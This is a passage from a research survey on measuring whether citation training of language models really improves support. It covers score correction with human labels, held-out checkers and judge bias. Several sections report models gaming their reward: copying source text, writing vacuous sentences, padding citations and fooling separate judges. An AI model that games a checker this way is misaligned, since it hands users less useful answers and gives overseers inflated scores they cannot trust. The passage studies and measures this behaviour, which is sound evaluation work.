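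Annotators also need to check statements without citations. In Shao and colleagues' DR Tulu reward, the judge labels whether each uncited claim needs a citation, and a claim that doesn't need one receives full marks for support. A model could therefore raise its reward by writing more claims that the judge labels as not needing a citation. Annotators who checked only the cited claims would miss this.

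Human labels contain mistakes too. If an annotator wrongly rejects 5% of supported statements and wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported ones, a real gain of ten points will appear as nine. Having two people judge each statement and discuss their disagreements would reduce this error but roughly double the cost.

### Correcting a checker's score

A few hundred human labels can correct a score that a checker computed over thousands of statements. The most direct method is to use the labels to remeasure the checker's error rates on the trained model's answers, then estimate true support with the earlier formula, $\hat p = (m-f)/(s-f)$, where $m$ is the checker's score.

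Suppose a trained model writes 5,000 statements and the checker passes 74% of them. People label a random sample of 300 and find 180 supported and 120 unsupported. The checker passed 162 of the supported statements, for a hit rate $s$ of 0.9, and 60 of the unsupported ones, for a false-pass rate $f$ of 0.5. The estimated share of all 5,000 statements that are supported is (0.74 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 60%.

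Evaluators must do the same for the model before training, using labels on that model's own answers. The difference between the two estimates is an estimate of the real gain.

An honest correction also reports its uncertainty. If $N$ is the number of statements the checker scored, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers that people labelled as supported and unsupported, the variance of the estimate is approximately

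$$
\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{N} + \frac{\hat p^2\, s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\hat p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right].
$$

The first term in the brackets is very small when $N$ is large. The other two come from estimating the hit rate and false-pass rate with few labels, and dividing by $(s-f)^2$ magnifies them. In the example, the 95% margin of error is 11.5 points.

That is worse than ignoring the checker, because the human labels alone (180 of 300 statements supported) give an estimate of 60% with a margin of only 5.5 points. Solving the formula makes more sense when the labels come from one set of questions and the score from another. The share of supported statements may then differ between the two sets, while the checker's error rates are similar because the same model wrote the answers to both.

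Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) cites as the original source a paper that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. In its simplest form, the method takes the checker's score on all the statements and adds the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on the labelled ones:

$$
\hat p = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - c_i).
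$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if people find statement $i$ supported and $c_i$ is 1 if the checker passes it. In the example, the checker passed 222 of the 300 labelled statements and people found 180 of them supported, so the correction is −14 percentage points and the estimate is again 60%.

This estimate does not require the checker's errors to be random, rare or the same as before training. If training has taught the model to trigger false passes, they appear in the labelled sample and the correction removes their effect on average. But the labelled statements must be a random sample of those the trained model produces.

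Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) improved the method in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* by dividing the data into groups and sampling from each. They derived confidence intervals that remain valid without any assumptions about the automatic labels. For citations, researchers could divide statements into those the checker passed and those it failed. In the example, people accept 73% of the first group and 23% of the second. Weighting these by the groups' sizes, 74% and 26%, again gives 60%. Researchers could also group statements by how much wording each copies from its sources, since checkers often make mistakes on copied text.

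The table compares the margins of error for 300 labels, assuming that the statements are independent, 60% of them are truly supported and the hit rate is 0.9. The columns differ only in the false-pass rate.

| Method | Margin if the false-pass rate is 0.2 | Margin if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Solving the formula for true support | 5.9 points | 11.5 points |
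| Simple prediction-powered inference | 4.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Labels grouped by the checker's verdict | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |

With the better checker, grouping the labels helps almost as much as doubling their number. With the worse one, no method does much better than using the human labels alone. Therefore, if a model has learned to exploit a checker's mistakes, the checker saves little human work, even when researchers correct its score properly.

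### Error rates borrowed from another model

Measuring a checker's error rates once and reusing them for every model would require less labelling. Godbole and Jia tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of labelled texts from six language models. They used the labels for one model's texts to adjust the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, then estimated the share of unsupported statements for each of the other five models. They repeated this using each model's labels in turn.

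They tried three adjustments. For the first, they put the borrowed error rates into the formula and solved for true support. The other two changed the checker's threshold, the probability of support above which a statement passes. They chose one threshold to bring the checker's estimate as close as possible to the human figure for the labelled model, and the other to maximise balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error for the other five models, in percentage points.

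| Type of text | No adjustment | Borrowed error rates | Threshold set to match the human figure | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to MS MARCO questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts based on Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Adjusting with borrowed error rates made the estimates worse on three of the four types of text. The results were especially poor when the labels came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model with the fewest unsupported statements. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the average error rose from 4.5 points without adjustment to 65.6 with it. Godbole and Jia explain that there were too few unsupported statements to estimate the checker's error rates well, and they advise against using the best system to estimate them.

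A successful citation model creates the same difficulty. If 90% of its statements have support, a sample of 300 contains only about 30 unsupported ones. If the checker's false-pass rate is 0.2, the margin of error on that rate is about 14 points. This produces an error of only about two points in the model's estimated support, because unsupported statements are rare. The same uncertainty could shift the estimate by ten points for an earlier version of the model with 50% support.

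Choosing the threshold so that the checker's figure matched the human one helped on all four types of text, because false passes and wrong rejections then cancel out. But how well they cancel depends on the mix of statements, and the error for the worst-estimated model was still 13.1 points on the Yelp texts. None of the six models had trained on the checker's verdicts, so a threshold chosen before such training could do worse afterwards.

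START's human evaluation gives another example of the problem. Using the error rates from Gao and colleagues' study to correct TRUE's scores gives these estimates:

| System | TRUE's score | Corrected with borrowed rates | According to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 66.2% | 70.0% | 76.2% |
| Fine-grained rewards | 52.0% | 49.5% | 58.4% |
| Distilled from Llama 3 70B | 39.2% | 31.0% | 54.6% |
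| Self-RAG | 40.8% | 33.4% | 45.7% |

The correction brings START's score closer to the human figure but moves the other three further away. Sampling error and the different questions account for some of the mismatch, but the agreement Gao and colleagues measured in 2023 is still not a safe basis for correcting the scores of later models.

### How many statements people need to read

Suppose one model's citations support 70% of its statements and another's support 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need the following number of labelled statements from each model:

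$$
n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.2\,\big]}{(0.8-0.7)^2} \approx 290.
$$

The number of statements needed rises quickly as the difference between models shrinks. Distinguishing a model at 70% from one at 75% takes about 1,250 statements per model. With 120, the likely size of START's sample, a model at 70% would have to be compared with one at about 85% for the same chance of detecting a difference.

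These numbers assume that the statements' labels are independent. Labels from the same answer usually aren't, because relying on one irrelevant passage can leave most of the answer's sentences unsupported. If each answer has $k$ statements and the correlation between their labels is $\rho$, the required number of statements grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. With four statements per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. Telling 70% from 80% then takes about 550 statements from 138 answers per model. Labelling one statement from each of 290 answers would require about half as many judgments, but annotators would have to read more questions and passages.

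Having both models answer the same questions can reduce the number of human labels needed, because a hard question or poor search results affect both models. Researchers should then compare the models question by question rather than treat the two sets of labels as separate samples.

Detecting inflation takes more labels than detecting an improvement. In the earlier example of a model that learned to copy its sources' wording, the checker measured a gain of 15 points when the real gain was 10. To detect that 5-point discrepancy, researchers would need to compare human and automatic verdicts on about 1,100 independent statements from the model before training and another 1,100 from after training. With two annotators for each statement, that is about 4,400 human judgments.

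## Rescoring with a checker that took no part in training

A held-out checker can rescore thousands of a trained model's statements for far less than the cost of human labels. The few published results of this kind suggest that citation training can produce gains that an outside checker also detects. But none of the papers on the seven methods compared earlier seems to include the full test. The closest complete example, from medicine and science, gave opposite results for a weak and a strong training judge. Checkers also tend to make the same mistakes, so a gain that two of them detect may still be partly false.

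### Comparing the gains of two checkers

The model answers the same questions before and after training. Researchers score both sets of answers with the training checker and with a held-out checker, then compare the gain in score under each. Because both checkers score the same answers, any difference between the gains comes from the checkers.

That difference need not be inflation, because a checker with steady error rates measures only a fraction of a real gain. The fraction is the checker's hit rate minus its false-pass rate, and it varies widely between checkers. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. The last column below gives the gain each checker would measure if a model's true support rose by ten points and the checker's error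 rates stayed the same.

| Checker | Hit rate | False-pass rate | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 0.90 | 0.46 | 4.4 points |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 0.50 | 0.08 | 4.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.08 | 3.8 points |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.04 | 2.6 points |
| DeBERTa, an NLI model | 0.25 | 0.03 | 2.2 points |

A held-out checker could therefore measure half the training checker's gain even if training had inflated nothing. Let $G_T$ be the gain according to the training checker and $G_H$ the gain according to the held-out one, with hit rates $s$ and false-pass rates $f$ measured before training. If the held-out checker's error rates stay the same, the part of $G_T$ that real improvement does not explain is

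$$
\text{excess} = G_T - \frac{s_T - f_T}{s_H - f_H}\, G_H .
$$

In the earlier example, where true support rose from 50% to 60% and false passes also rose, the training checker measured a gain of 19 points. A held-out checker with AttrScore's error rates would measure 4.4 points. Dividing 4.4 by 0.44 recovers the real gain of ten points. The training checker should have measured that gain as seven points, so 12 of its 19 points are excess. Comparing 19 with 4.4 directly would overstate the excess, suggesting that three quarters of the measured gain was false.

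### TRUE and AttrScore as rewards

Huang and colleagues ran a rough version of this test by accident. Starting from the same model, they trained one version by rejection sampling with TRUE and another by reinforcement learning with AttrScore, then scored both with TRUE. TRUE was therefore a held-out checker only for the reinforcement learning version. If training on TRUE's verdicts inflates TRUE's score, the rejection sampling version should show the larger gain.

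The table gives citation recall for models trained on ALCE's three datasets together and for models trained on one dataset at a time.

| Training | ASQA, together | ELI5, together | ASQA, one at a time | ELI5, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.80 | 49.69 | 69.30 | 49.37 |
| Reinforcement learning with AttrScore | 76.30 | 51.29 | 71.86 | 49.76 |
| Rejection sampling with TRUE, sentence by sentence | 76.71 | 58.75 | 77.65 | 61.27 |
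| Rejection sampling with TRUE, whole answers | 74.86 | 54.10 | 77.84 | 55.93 |

When Huang and colleagues trained on the combined datasets, recall on ELI5 rose by 9.1 points with TRUE as the reward and by 1.6 with AttrScore. On ASQA, the two methods ended within half a point of each other. When they trained a separate model for each dataset, sentence-level sampling with TRUE led by almost six points on ASQA and more than 11 on ELI5.

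Three of the four comparisons fit the idea that TRUE favours models trained on its verdicts, but they are weak evidence for it because the training algorithm changed along with the checker. In the last row, rejection sampling on whole answers also used TRUE, but it gained only 4.4 points on ELI5 and almost nothing on ASQA when the datasets were combined. Changing the search method while keeping the same checker shifted the ELI5 gain by nearly five points.

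AttrScore may also provide a worse training signal. Goo and colleagues tested what is probably the same model, and it accepted almost half of the unsupported claims as supported. A reward that lenient does little to discourage a model from making such claims.

One result suggests that what a model learns from one checker carries over to another. Huang and colleagues trained a model by rejection sampling with TRUE and then by reinforcement learning with AttrScore. Citation precision on ELI5, as measured by TRUE, rose by another five points after the reinforcement learning. That stage did not use TRUE's verdicts, although it applied the same ALCE formulas with AttrScore.

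The Trust-Align paper makes a similar comparison between its own training data, which Song and colleagues selected partly with ALCE's citation measures, and data from a pipeline in which GPT-4 found and corrected errors. On ASQA, citation F1, which an NLI model scored, was 83.9 with the Trust-Align data and 78.5 with the GPT-4 data. On ELI5, it was 48.4 and 42.4. Another experiment in the paper makes it less likely that this lead came from training on the scoring measures. Citation F1 on ELI5 fell by 5.6 points without the data aimed at citation errors, the part most closely tied to the scorer, and by 10.2 without the data aimed at incomplete answers, which has no direct tie to the scorer.

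### Support and truth on ExpertQA

Huang and colleagues also tested their model on ExpertQA, which has 2,169 questions from specialised fields and was not used in training. The model's AutoAIS score rose from 51.33 after the imitation stage to 66.12 after all the training. Its score on FActScore, a second automatic measure, rose only from 83.46 to 83.78.

FActScore does not test whether the AutoAIS gain is real, because it measures the share of an answer's claims that are true, regardless of what the answer cites. The sentence saying that Ada Lorne designed Harrow lighthouse is just as true if it cites passage B, which gives only the height and location. If training moved the citation to passage A, AutoAIS would rise and FActScore would not change.

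Results from the untrained model confirm how little FActScore responds to citations. With only examples in its prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 19.63 on AutoAIS and 82.77 on FActScore. Learning to imitate ChatGPT raised its AutoAIS score by almost 32 points and its FActScore by less than one. The flat FActScore is therefore not evidence that AutoAIS was inflated, but it does show that the trained model did not improve its citation support by writing more false claims.

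AutoAIS is not an independent check on the new questions either, because it probably used TRUE again. Its figures also reflect shorter answers, as the total number of sentences fell from 7,293 to 6,256. Its percentages imply that it marked about 1,430 fewer sentences as unsupported but only about 390 more as supported.

### SelfCite: a reward without a checker

In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to cite, using the model's own probabilities as the reward instead of an attribution checker. If a statement depends on certain sentences in the source, removing those sentences should make the model less likely to write the statement, and keeping only those sentences should leave the probability about the same.

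For a statement $r$, a full source text $C$ and cited sentences $E$, the reward adds these two effects:

$$
\big[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)\big] = \log \frac{p(r \mid E)}{p(r \mid C \setminus E)} .
$$

The probability given the full text cancels. The sentence saying that Harrow lighthouse lost its last keeper in 1968 and its light in 1995 needs both passages C and D. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.4 given only C and D, and 0.01 given only A and B. The reward for citing C and D is then log 40, or about 3.7. If the model cites C alone, the probabilities might be 0.05 given C and 0.04 given the other three passages, for a reward of only about 0.2.

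For each statement, the researchers sampled ten possible sets of citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They left the statement unchanged, so this step could not favour wording that happens to score well with a checker. They then used the original and improved citations as preference pairs for SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

GPT-4o scored SelfCite's citations on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents. GPT-4o had no role in the reward, and the starting model's citation data came from a pipeline built on GLM-4, a different company's model. Average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten citations for each statement. The gain is much smaller than START's 56.5 points, but SelfCite started from a model that already cited well, and the two papers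 used different scorers.

The separate judge's scores also showed that some training runs had gone wrong. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents to answer.

| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 | Average citation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 84 tokens |
| Longest of ten citations, no training | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 140 tokens |
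| Trained on 2,000 examples | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 106 tokens |
| Trained without balancing citation length | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 153 tokens |
| Trained on 8,000 examples | 63.6 | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195 tokens |

The reward is slightly higher for long citations. To stop the model from just citing more, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the worse answer in a pair when its citations were shorter. Without this step, the model's citations grew much longer and its F1 fell below the starting model's. Training on four times as many examples erased almost all of the gain. In the successful run, recall and precision both rose, which did not happen when citations only got longer.

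SelfCite's reward identifies the text a model relied on, even if that text doesn't support the statement. If a model misread passage D and wrote that the coastguard closed the lighthouse because of satellite navigation, removing D would probably make that sentence less likely, so citing D could earn a good reward even though a competent judge would reject the citation. Because the reward and the judge fail in different ways, a gain in GPT-4o's score is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the reward. Chuang and colleagues do not report how much the reward rose, so their results do not show how much scoring with the reward would have overstated the gain.

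TRUE can also serve as a held-out checker. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) represents a citation marker as the average of the cited passage's word representations instead of as an arbitrary symbol. None of its training losses uses a checker's verdicts. Scored by TRUE, average citation F1 across ALCE's three datasets was 32.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and 53.2 with the *C2-Cite* method, using the same synthetic training data. FRONT scored 50.3 in the same comparison.

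### Rescoring with several judges

The most thorough rescoring experiment covers medical and scientific answers, not citations. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B to satisfy a list of criteria written for each question. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then rescored the answers against the same criteria.

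When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the score it gave rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these credits at the first check and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the two scores stayed close, and the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

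An external medical benchmark, HealthBench, showed the same split. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end of training.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, so TRUE's 85% agreement with human readers does not rule out the same outcome. However, a question about one statement and its sources may be harder to exploit than a long list of criteria.

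Published checks of citations with a second judge are much smaller. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) trained models to cite documents from memory. It first scored short answers against a list of correct sources, then used GPT-4.1 to review them. In 7% of cases, the trained model had cited a document that supported the answer but was not the listed source, so the original score was too low.

*MCiteBench* (2025) used GPT-4o as its judge, then rescored 90 examples with DeepSeek V3. Every model scored slightly higher under DeepSeek V3, but the ranking stayed the same, with GPT-4o first. This is some evidence that GPT-4o did not rank first because it was judging itself. But the benchmark compared existing models and did not measure a gain from training.

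A held-out measure can work without a language model. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) planted the wording of a claim in a doctored passage and used exact string matching to check whether the model cited that passage for the claim. About one in seven cited sentences from an ordinary instruction-tuned model failed the test. Three search agents trained from that model to give correct answers did no better. The test shares no training data or judging tendencies with TRUE or GPT-4o, but it covers only one kind of bad citation. Its results can also be disputed because the doctored passage does contain the claim's words.

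### Why a held-out checker is only partly independent

A new checker can resemble the old one in its training data, its model family or its definition of support. The best measurements of the first two come from research on preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on the output of a related model.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge these students against each other. The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that two judges give that student, as a percentage of that average. If one judge gave its student a 62% win rate and the other gave the same student 38%, the average would be 50% and the excess would be 24% of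 that average. The table gives scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Judge's relation to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, which wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Older series from the same company | 2.8% |
| Same model, which only chose between two answers | 5.2% |

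Replacing a judge with another from the same series left more than a third of the bias in place. A researcher who trains a model with GPT-4o and rescores it with GPT-4-turbo has therefore tested for only part of the bias.

The last row is closest to citation training, because a citation checker usually selects answers rather than writing them. The bias in that row was small, at 5.2%, which supports the defenders of shared checkers. However, those students learned from one choice between two answers per prompt. Rejection sampling can choose among many more candidates, and START repeats the process for three rounds. Li and colleagues also found less leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, than on subjective ones. Whether a passage supports a statement is usually closer to a question with a definite answer.

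Judges from different companies are not always independent either. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, leakage was −0.1% with Mistral 7B as the student and 1.7% with Qwen 2.5 14B. These two judges may have little bias towards their own students, or they may share preferences. Comparing them does not show which explanation is correct.

Style is part of the cause, since leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits. Several citation methods start by imitating ChatGPT's answers, so a GPT judge could favour the trained models for their style rather than their citations. Measuring the gain from the end of the imitation stage would largely remove this bias.

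A shared definition of support is harder to notice. Replacing TRUE with LQAC, which builds on AutoAIS, changes the model but keeps much of the same test. AttrScore's original design differs more. According to *CiteEval*, it assesses each citation separately and labels it attributable, extrapolatory (going beyond the source) or contradictory. The lighthouse sentence that needs passages C and D together would pass ALCE's recall rule, but under AttrScore neither citation would fully support it. If training taught a model to write more such sentences, the two measures would show different gains even if neither made a mistake.

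The Scale AI experiment shows that the definition can change the result. The panel and the training judges used the same criteria, and with the stronger training judge, both scored the model as improved. Gupta and Joshi report that frontier models comparing whole answers without the criteria rated the untrained model's answer higher on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

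Unrelated judges can also make the same kinds of mistakes because the same parts of the task are hard. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost identical. The two most common errors were crediting answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion and crediting answers that were on topic but lacked the required claim. Both have close equivalents in citation checking, where a source may support only part of a statement or be relevant without supporting it.

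Agreement among judges from several companies is good evidence on ordinary text. Leung and colleagues had six models from three companies label 1,248 decisions about citations. The models were unanimous on 870, and a human reviewer confirmed those labels. But that text did not come from a model trained to satisfy a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used as the standard, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

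Even a moderate overlap in mistakes can hide most of the inflation. In the earlier example, the held-out checker correctly showed an excess of 12 points. If it instead shared some of the training checker's mistakes, so that its false-pass rate rose from 0.46 to 0.61 during training, it would measure a gain of 10.4 points instead of 4.4. The formula would convert this into an estimated real gain of almost 24 points, when the true gain is ten, and the apparent excess would shrink to 2.5 points.

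Adding more checkers does not solve this by itself. Goo and colleagues argue that a majority vote among checkers still has no connection to human judgment. In their tests, the share of citations judged unsupported in the same answers ranged from about 3% to 18% depending on the checker. They recommend choosing and calibrating a checker against human labels.

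## What changes in the answers of models trained on a checker's score

Training on a support score can change answers in ways that raise their scores from both human annotators and held-out checkers, even though readers learn less. For example, a sentence counts as supported if it is copied from the passage or is so general that almost any passage would support it. To detect these changes, researchers have to examine what the answers include and omit, as well as whether the cited passages support them.

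### Errors and trade-offs in the fine-grained rewards model

Huang and colleagues read 30 answers from their finished model, ten from each of ALCE's datasets. They noticed that the model's answers had become more extractive, meaning closer to the passages' wording, but gave no measurement. Of the citation errors they found, 63.16% were misread passages, 31.58% were redundant citations and 5.26% were mixed-up passage numbers. These percentages fit a total of 19 errors (12, six and one), so each error accounts for about five percentage points.

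Ten of the 12 misreadings distorted a single passage, and two combined several passages wrongly. Checkers tend to pass sentences that keep a passage's wording but distort its meaning. Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the misreadings TRUE accepted, so their count cannot show whether training exploited this weakness. Running TRUE on misread sentences from before and after training would show whether it did.

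Their tests with part of the reward removed also show how citation quality trades off against coverage. The table gives each model's citation recall and the share of reference answers or claims it covered.

| Reward | ASQA answers | ASQA citations | QAMPARI answers | QAMPARI citations | ELI5 claims | ELI5 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and citations | 40.2 | 77.7 | 17.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
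| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 11.2 | 62.9 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 23.1 | 16.0 | 13.6 | 41.1 |

When the models were trained with only the citation rewards, citation recall rose by less than two points on ASQA and ELI5, and coverage fell by less than one. The loss was much larger on QAMPARI, where answers are lists. The model gave over a quarter fewer correct items, and its citations did not improve. With only the correctness reward, the models wrote longer answers that covered more but had worse citations.

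*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) found a larger drop in answer quality with reinforcement learning. A citation-only reward raised citation F1 by 56% on the type of legal question used in training, but the answers' coverage and consistency fell below the baseline. This run still had the lowest citation score of the reinforcement learning runs on that dataset, so rewarding answer quality also improved the citations.

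### Copying

The most direct evidence on copying comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues' *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026). They rewarded models for the share of sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified as supported by the retrieved passages, and did not ask for citations. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that appeared verbatim in the passages.

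If $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the supported shares of copied sentences and of sentences the model wrote itself, and $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, the reward is

$$
R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).
$$

On ASQA before training, the checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. At these rates, a model that went from copying half its sentences to copying all of them would raise its reward from 90.3% to 95.8% without writing anything more reliable.

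The next table shows the results of training the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and favours those with above-average rewards. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question as its source.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Correct short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
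| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for drifting from the starting model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

After plain GRPO, 81% of the answers contained no sentence that the model had written itself. Scores from a held-out checker, MiniCheck-Flan-T5, would not have revealed this, because its support figure for the remaining self-written sentences rose from 82.5% to 96.1%.

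Most of this is not a checker error, because copying does improve support. In RAGTruth's human labels, which cover 131,087 sentences, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of the others. But here copying also left the answers with far fewer correct facts. The fine-grained rewards model's answers became more extractive without this loss on ASQA, where the share of correct short answers rose from 35.6% to 40.1% over the citation training.

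Measuring both how much the answers copy and how often they are correct separates these two cases. Near-copies that change a detail need human labels, because the checker could score them too high for sharing wording with the source.

### Saying less

Llama 3.1 8B learned an even simpler way to get the same reward. After plain GRPO, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." It scored 99.8% with both the training checker and the held-out checker, while its share of correct short answers fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. A careful reader would also accept that a passage about a song supports "A song was released", so no measure of support alone can detect this failure.

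START lost much less coverage of the reference claims. On ELI5, its coverage fell from 11.9% to 9.6% while its citation F1 rose from 10.0 to 65.6. Huang, Feng and colleagues also report both figures for training without preference pairs.

| | Citation F1 | Claims covered | Citation F1 without preference pairs | Claims covered without preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 10.0 | 11.9% | – | – |
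| After round 1 | 48.9 | 11.3% | 16.9 | 12.9% |
| After round 2 | 65.3 | 10.0% | 22.9 | 12.5% |
| After round 3 | 65.6 | 9.6% | 25.7 | 11.9% |

The first round raised citation F1 by 39 points and lowered coverage by 0.6 points. The next two rounds raised citation F1 by another 17 points and lowered coverage by another 1.7. The preference pairs account for most of the citation gain and apparently all of the coverage loss, although half of their purpose was to teach the model to prefer more complete answers.

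The model may not have been able to cite the claims it lost. Huang and colleagues found that the top five passages for their ELI5 questions contained only 9.1% of the reference claims, yet ChatGPT covered 13.5%, presumably by adding facts from memory. A model that learns to write only what its passages support should therefore lose some coverage, and START's final 9.6% is close to the 9.1% found in the passages. On ASQA, its coverage rose from 39.2% to 44.2%, and human annotators rated its answers the most comprehensive of the five systems they compared. START's fall on ELI5 probably reflects a real improvement in support that leaves readers with somewhat less information, rather than a collapse like Llama's.

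A better measure of omission would count only the reference claims that the retrieved passages contain. By this measure, Huang and colleagues' own models covered around 70% of the claims on ASQA and QAMPARI and more than 90% on ELI5. If START's coverage of such claims stayed level during training, the model dropped only claims it could not cite.

The same problem appears in models trained on factuality scores, which measure whether outside evidence, instead of cited passages, supports a claim. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with each of five published methods. The FAITH method had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%, because its answers had shrunk to an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 before retraining.

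Another method, FLAME, raised a model's accuracy on the short questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the model also declined more questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. Reporting refusals and the number of supported claims would show both changes.

### Avoiding claims that need several sources

A checker that wrongly rejects statements combining several passages can teach a model to stop writing them. For example, a reader can work out that the lighthouse ran for 27 years without a keeper by combining passages C and D, which date the last keeper's departure and the end of the light. If the checker rejects that conclusion and the model learns to leave it out, the score rises only because of the checker's error, and the reader loses a supported fact.

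There is little evidence that citation training has made models combine sources less often. Huang, Feng and colleagues report that START became good at combining information from several sources. The fine-grained rewards model still attempted to combine sources, as its two faulty combinations show, but these examples can't establish whether it did so less often than before. To find out, researchers could count the statements that need at least two passages before and after training, and have people label a sample to see whether the checker rejects good ones. A fall in the count together with many wrong rejections would suggest that the checker caused the fall.

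### Adding citations

Citing more passages can raise citation recall without improving the answer. Suppose a model cites three passages for every sentence and only one of them supports the sentence by itself. With a perfect checker, recall is 100% and precision is 33%, but the reader has to search three passages to find the useful one.

The fine-grained rewards include precision, which rose along with recall, so overall the model did not gain recall by adding useless citations. It still produced the six redundant citations in the 30 answers. Huang and colleagues say this can happen when no passage is relevant and the model answers from memory but cites a passage anyway.

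Some rewards directly encourage more citations. Part of the format reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* depends on the number of different snippets cited, up to six, and requires only that the snippets exist:

$$
R_{\text{fmt}} = Q\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n), \qquad n = \min(\text{snippets cited}/6,\ 1).
$$

Here $Q$ is the share of citations that point to real snippets, multiplied by the share of cited claims that are not trivially short, and $d$ measures how evenly the citations are spread. With $Q$ at 1 and $d$ unchanged, citing six snippets instead of one adds 0.17, whether or not the extra snippets help. This is an incentive to cite more snippets, but the separate reward for support can offset it, so the formula alone is not evidence that the trained agents changed.

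An evaluator that only counts citations is easier to exploit. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied citations that models write from memory. A preference model that saw only surface features of the citations preferred the output of post-trained models (those trained further after learning to predict text) 86% of the time. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that it was rewarding quantity. The same post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but Naboulsi notes that proving a reward caused the increase would require changing the reward during training.

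An attribution checker that reads the cited text would catch a source that doesn't exist. When the cited passages are real, human labels of citation precision can distinguish helpful additions from padding and from irrelevant passages that the checker wrongly credits.

### Rewards that counter these changes

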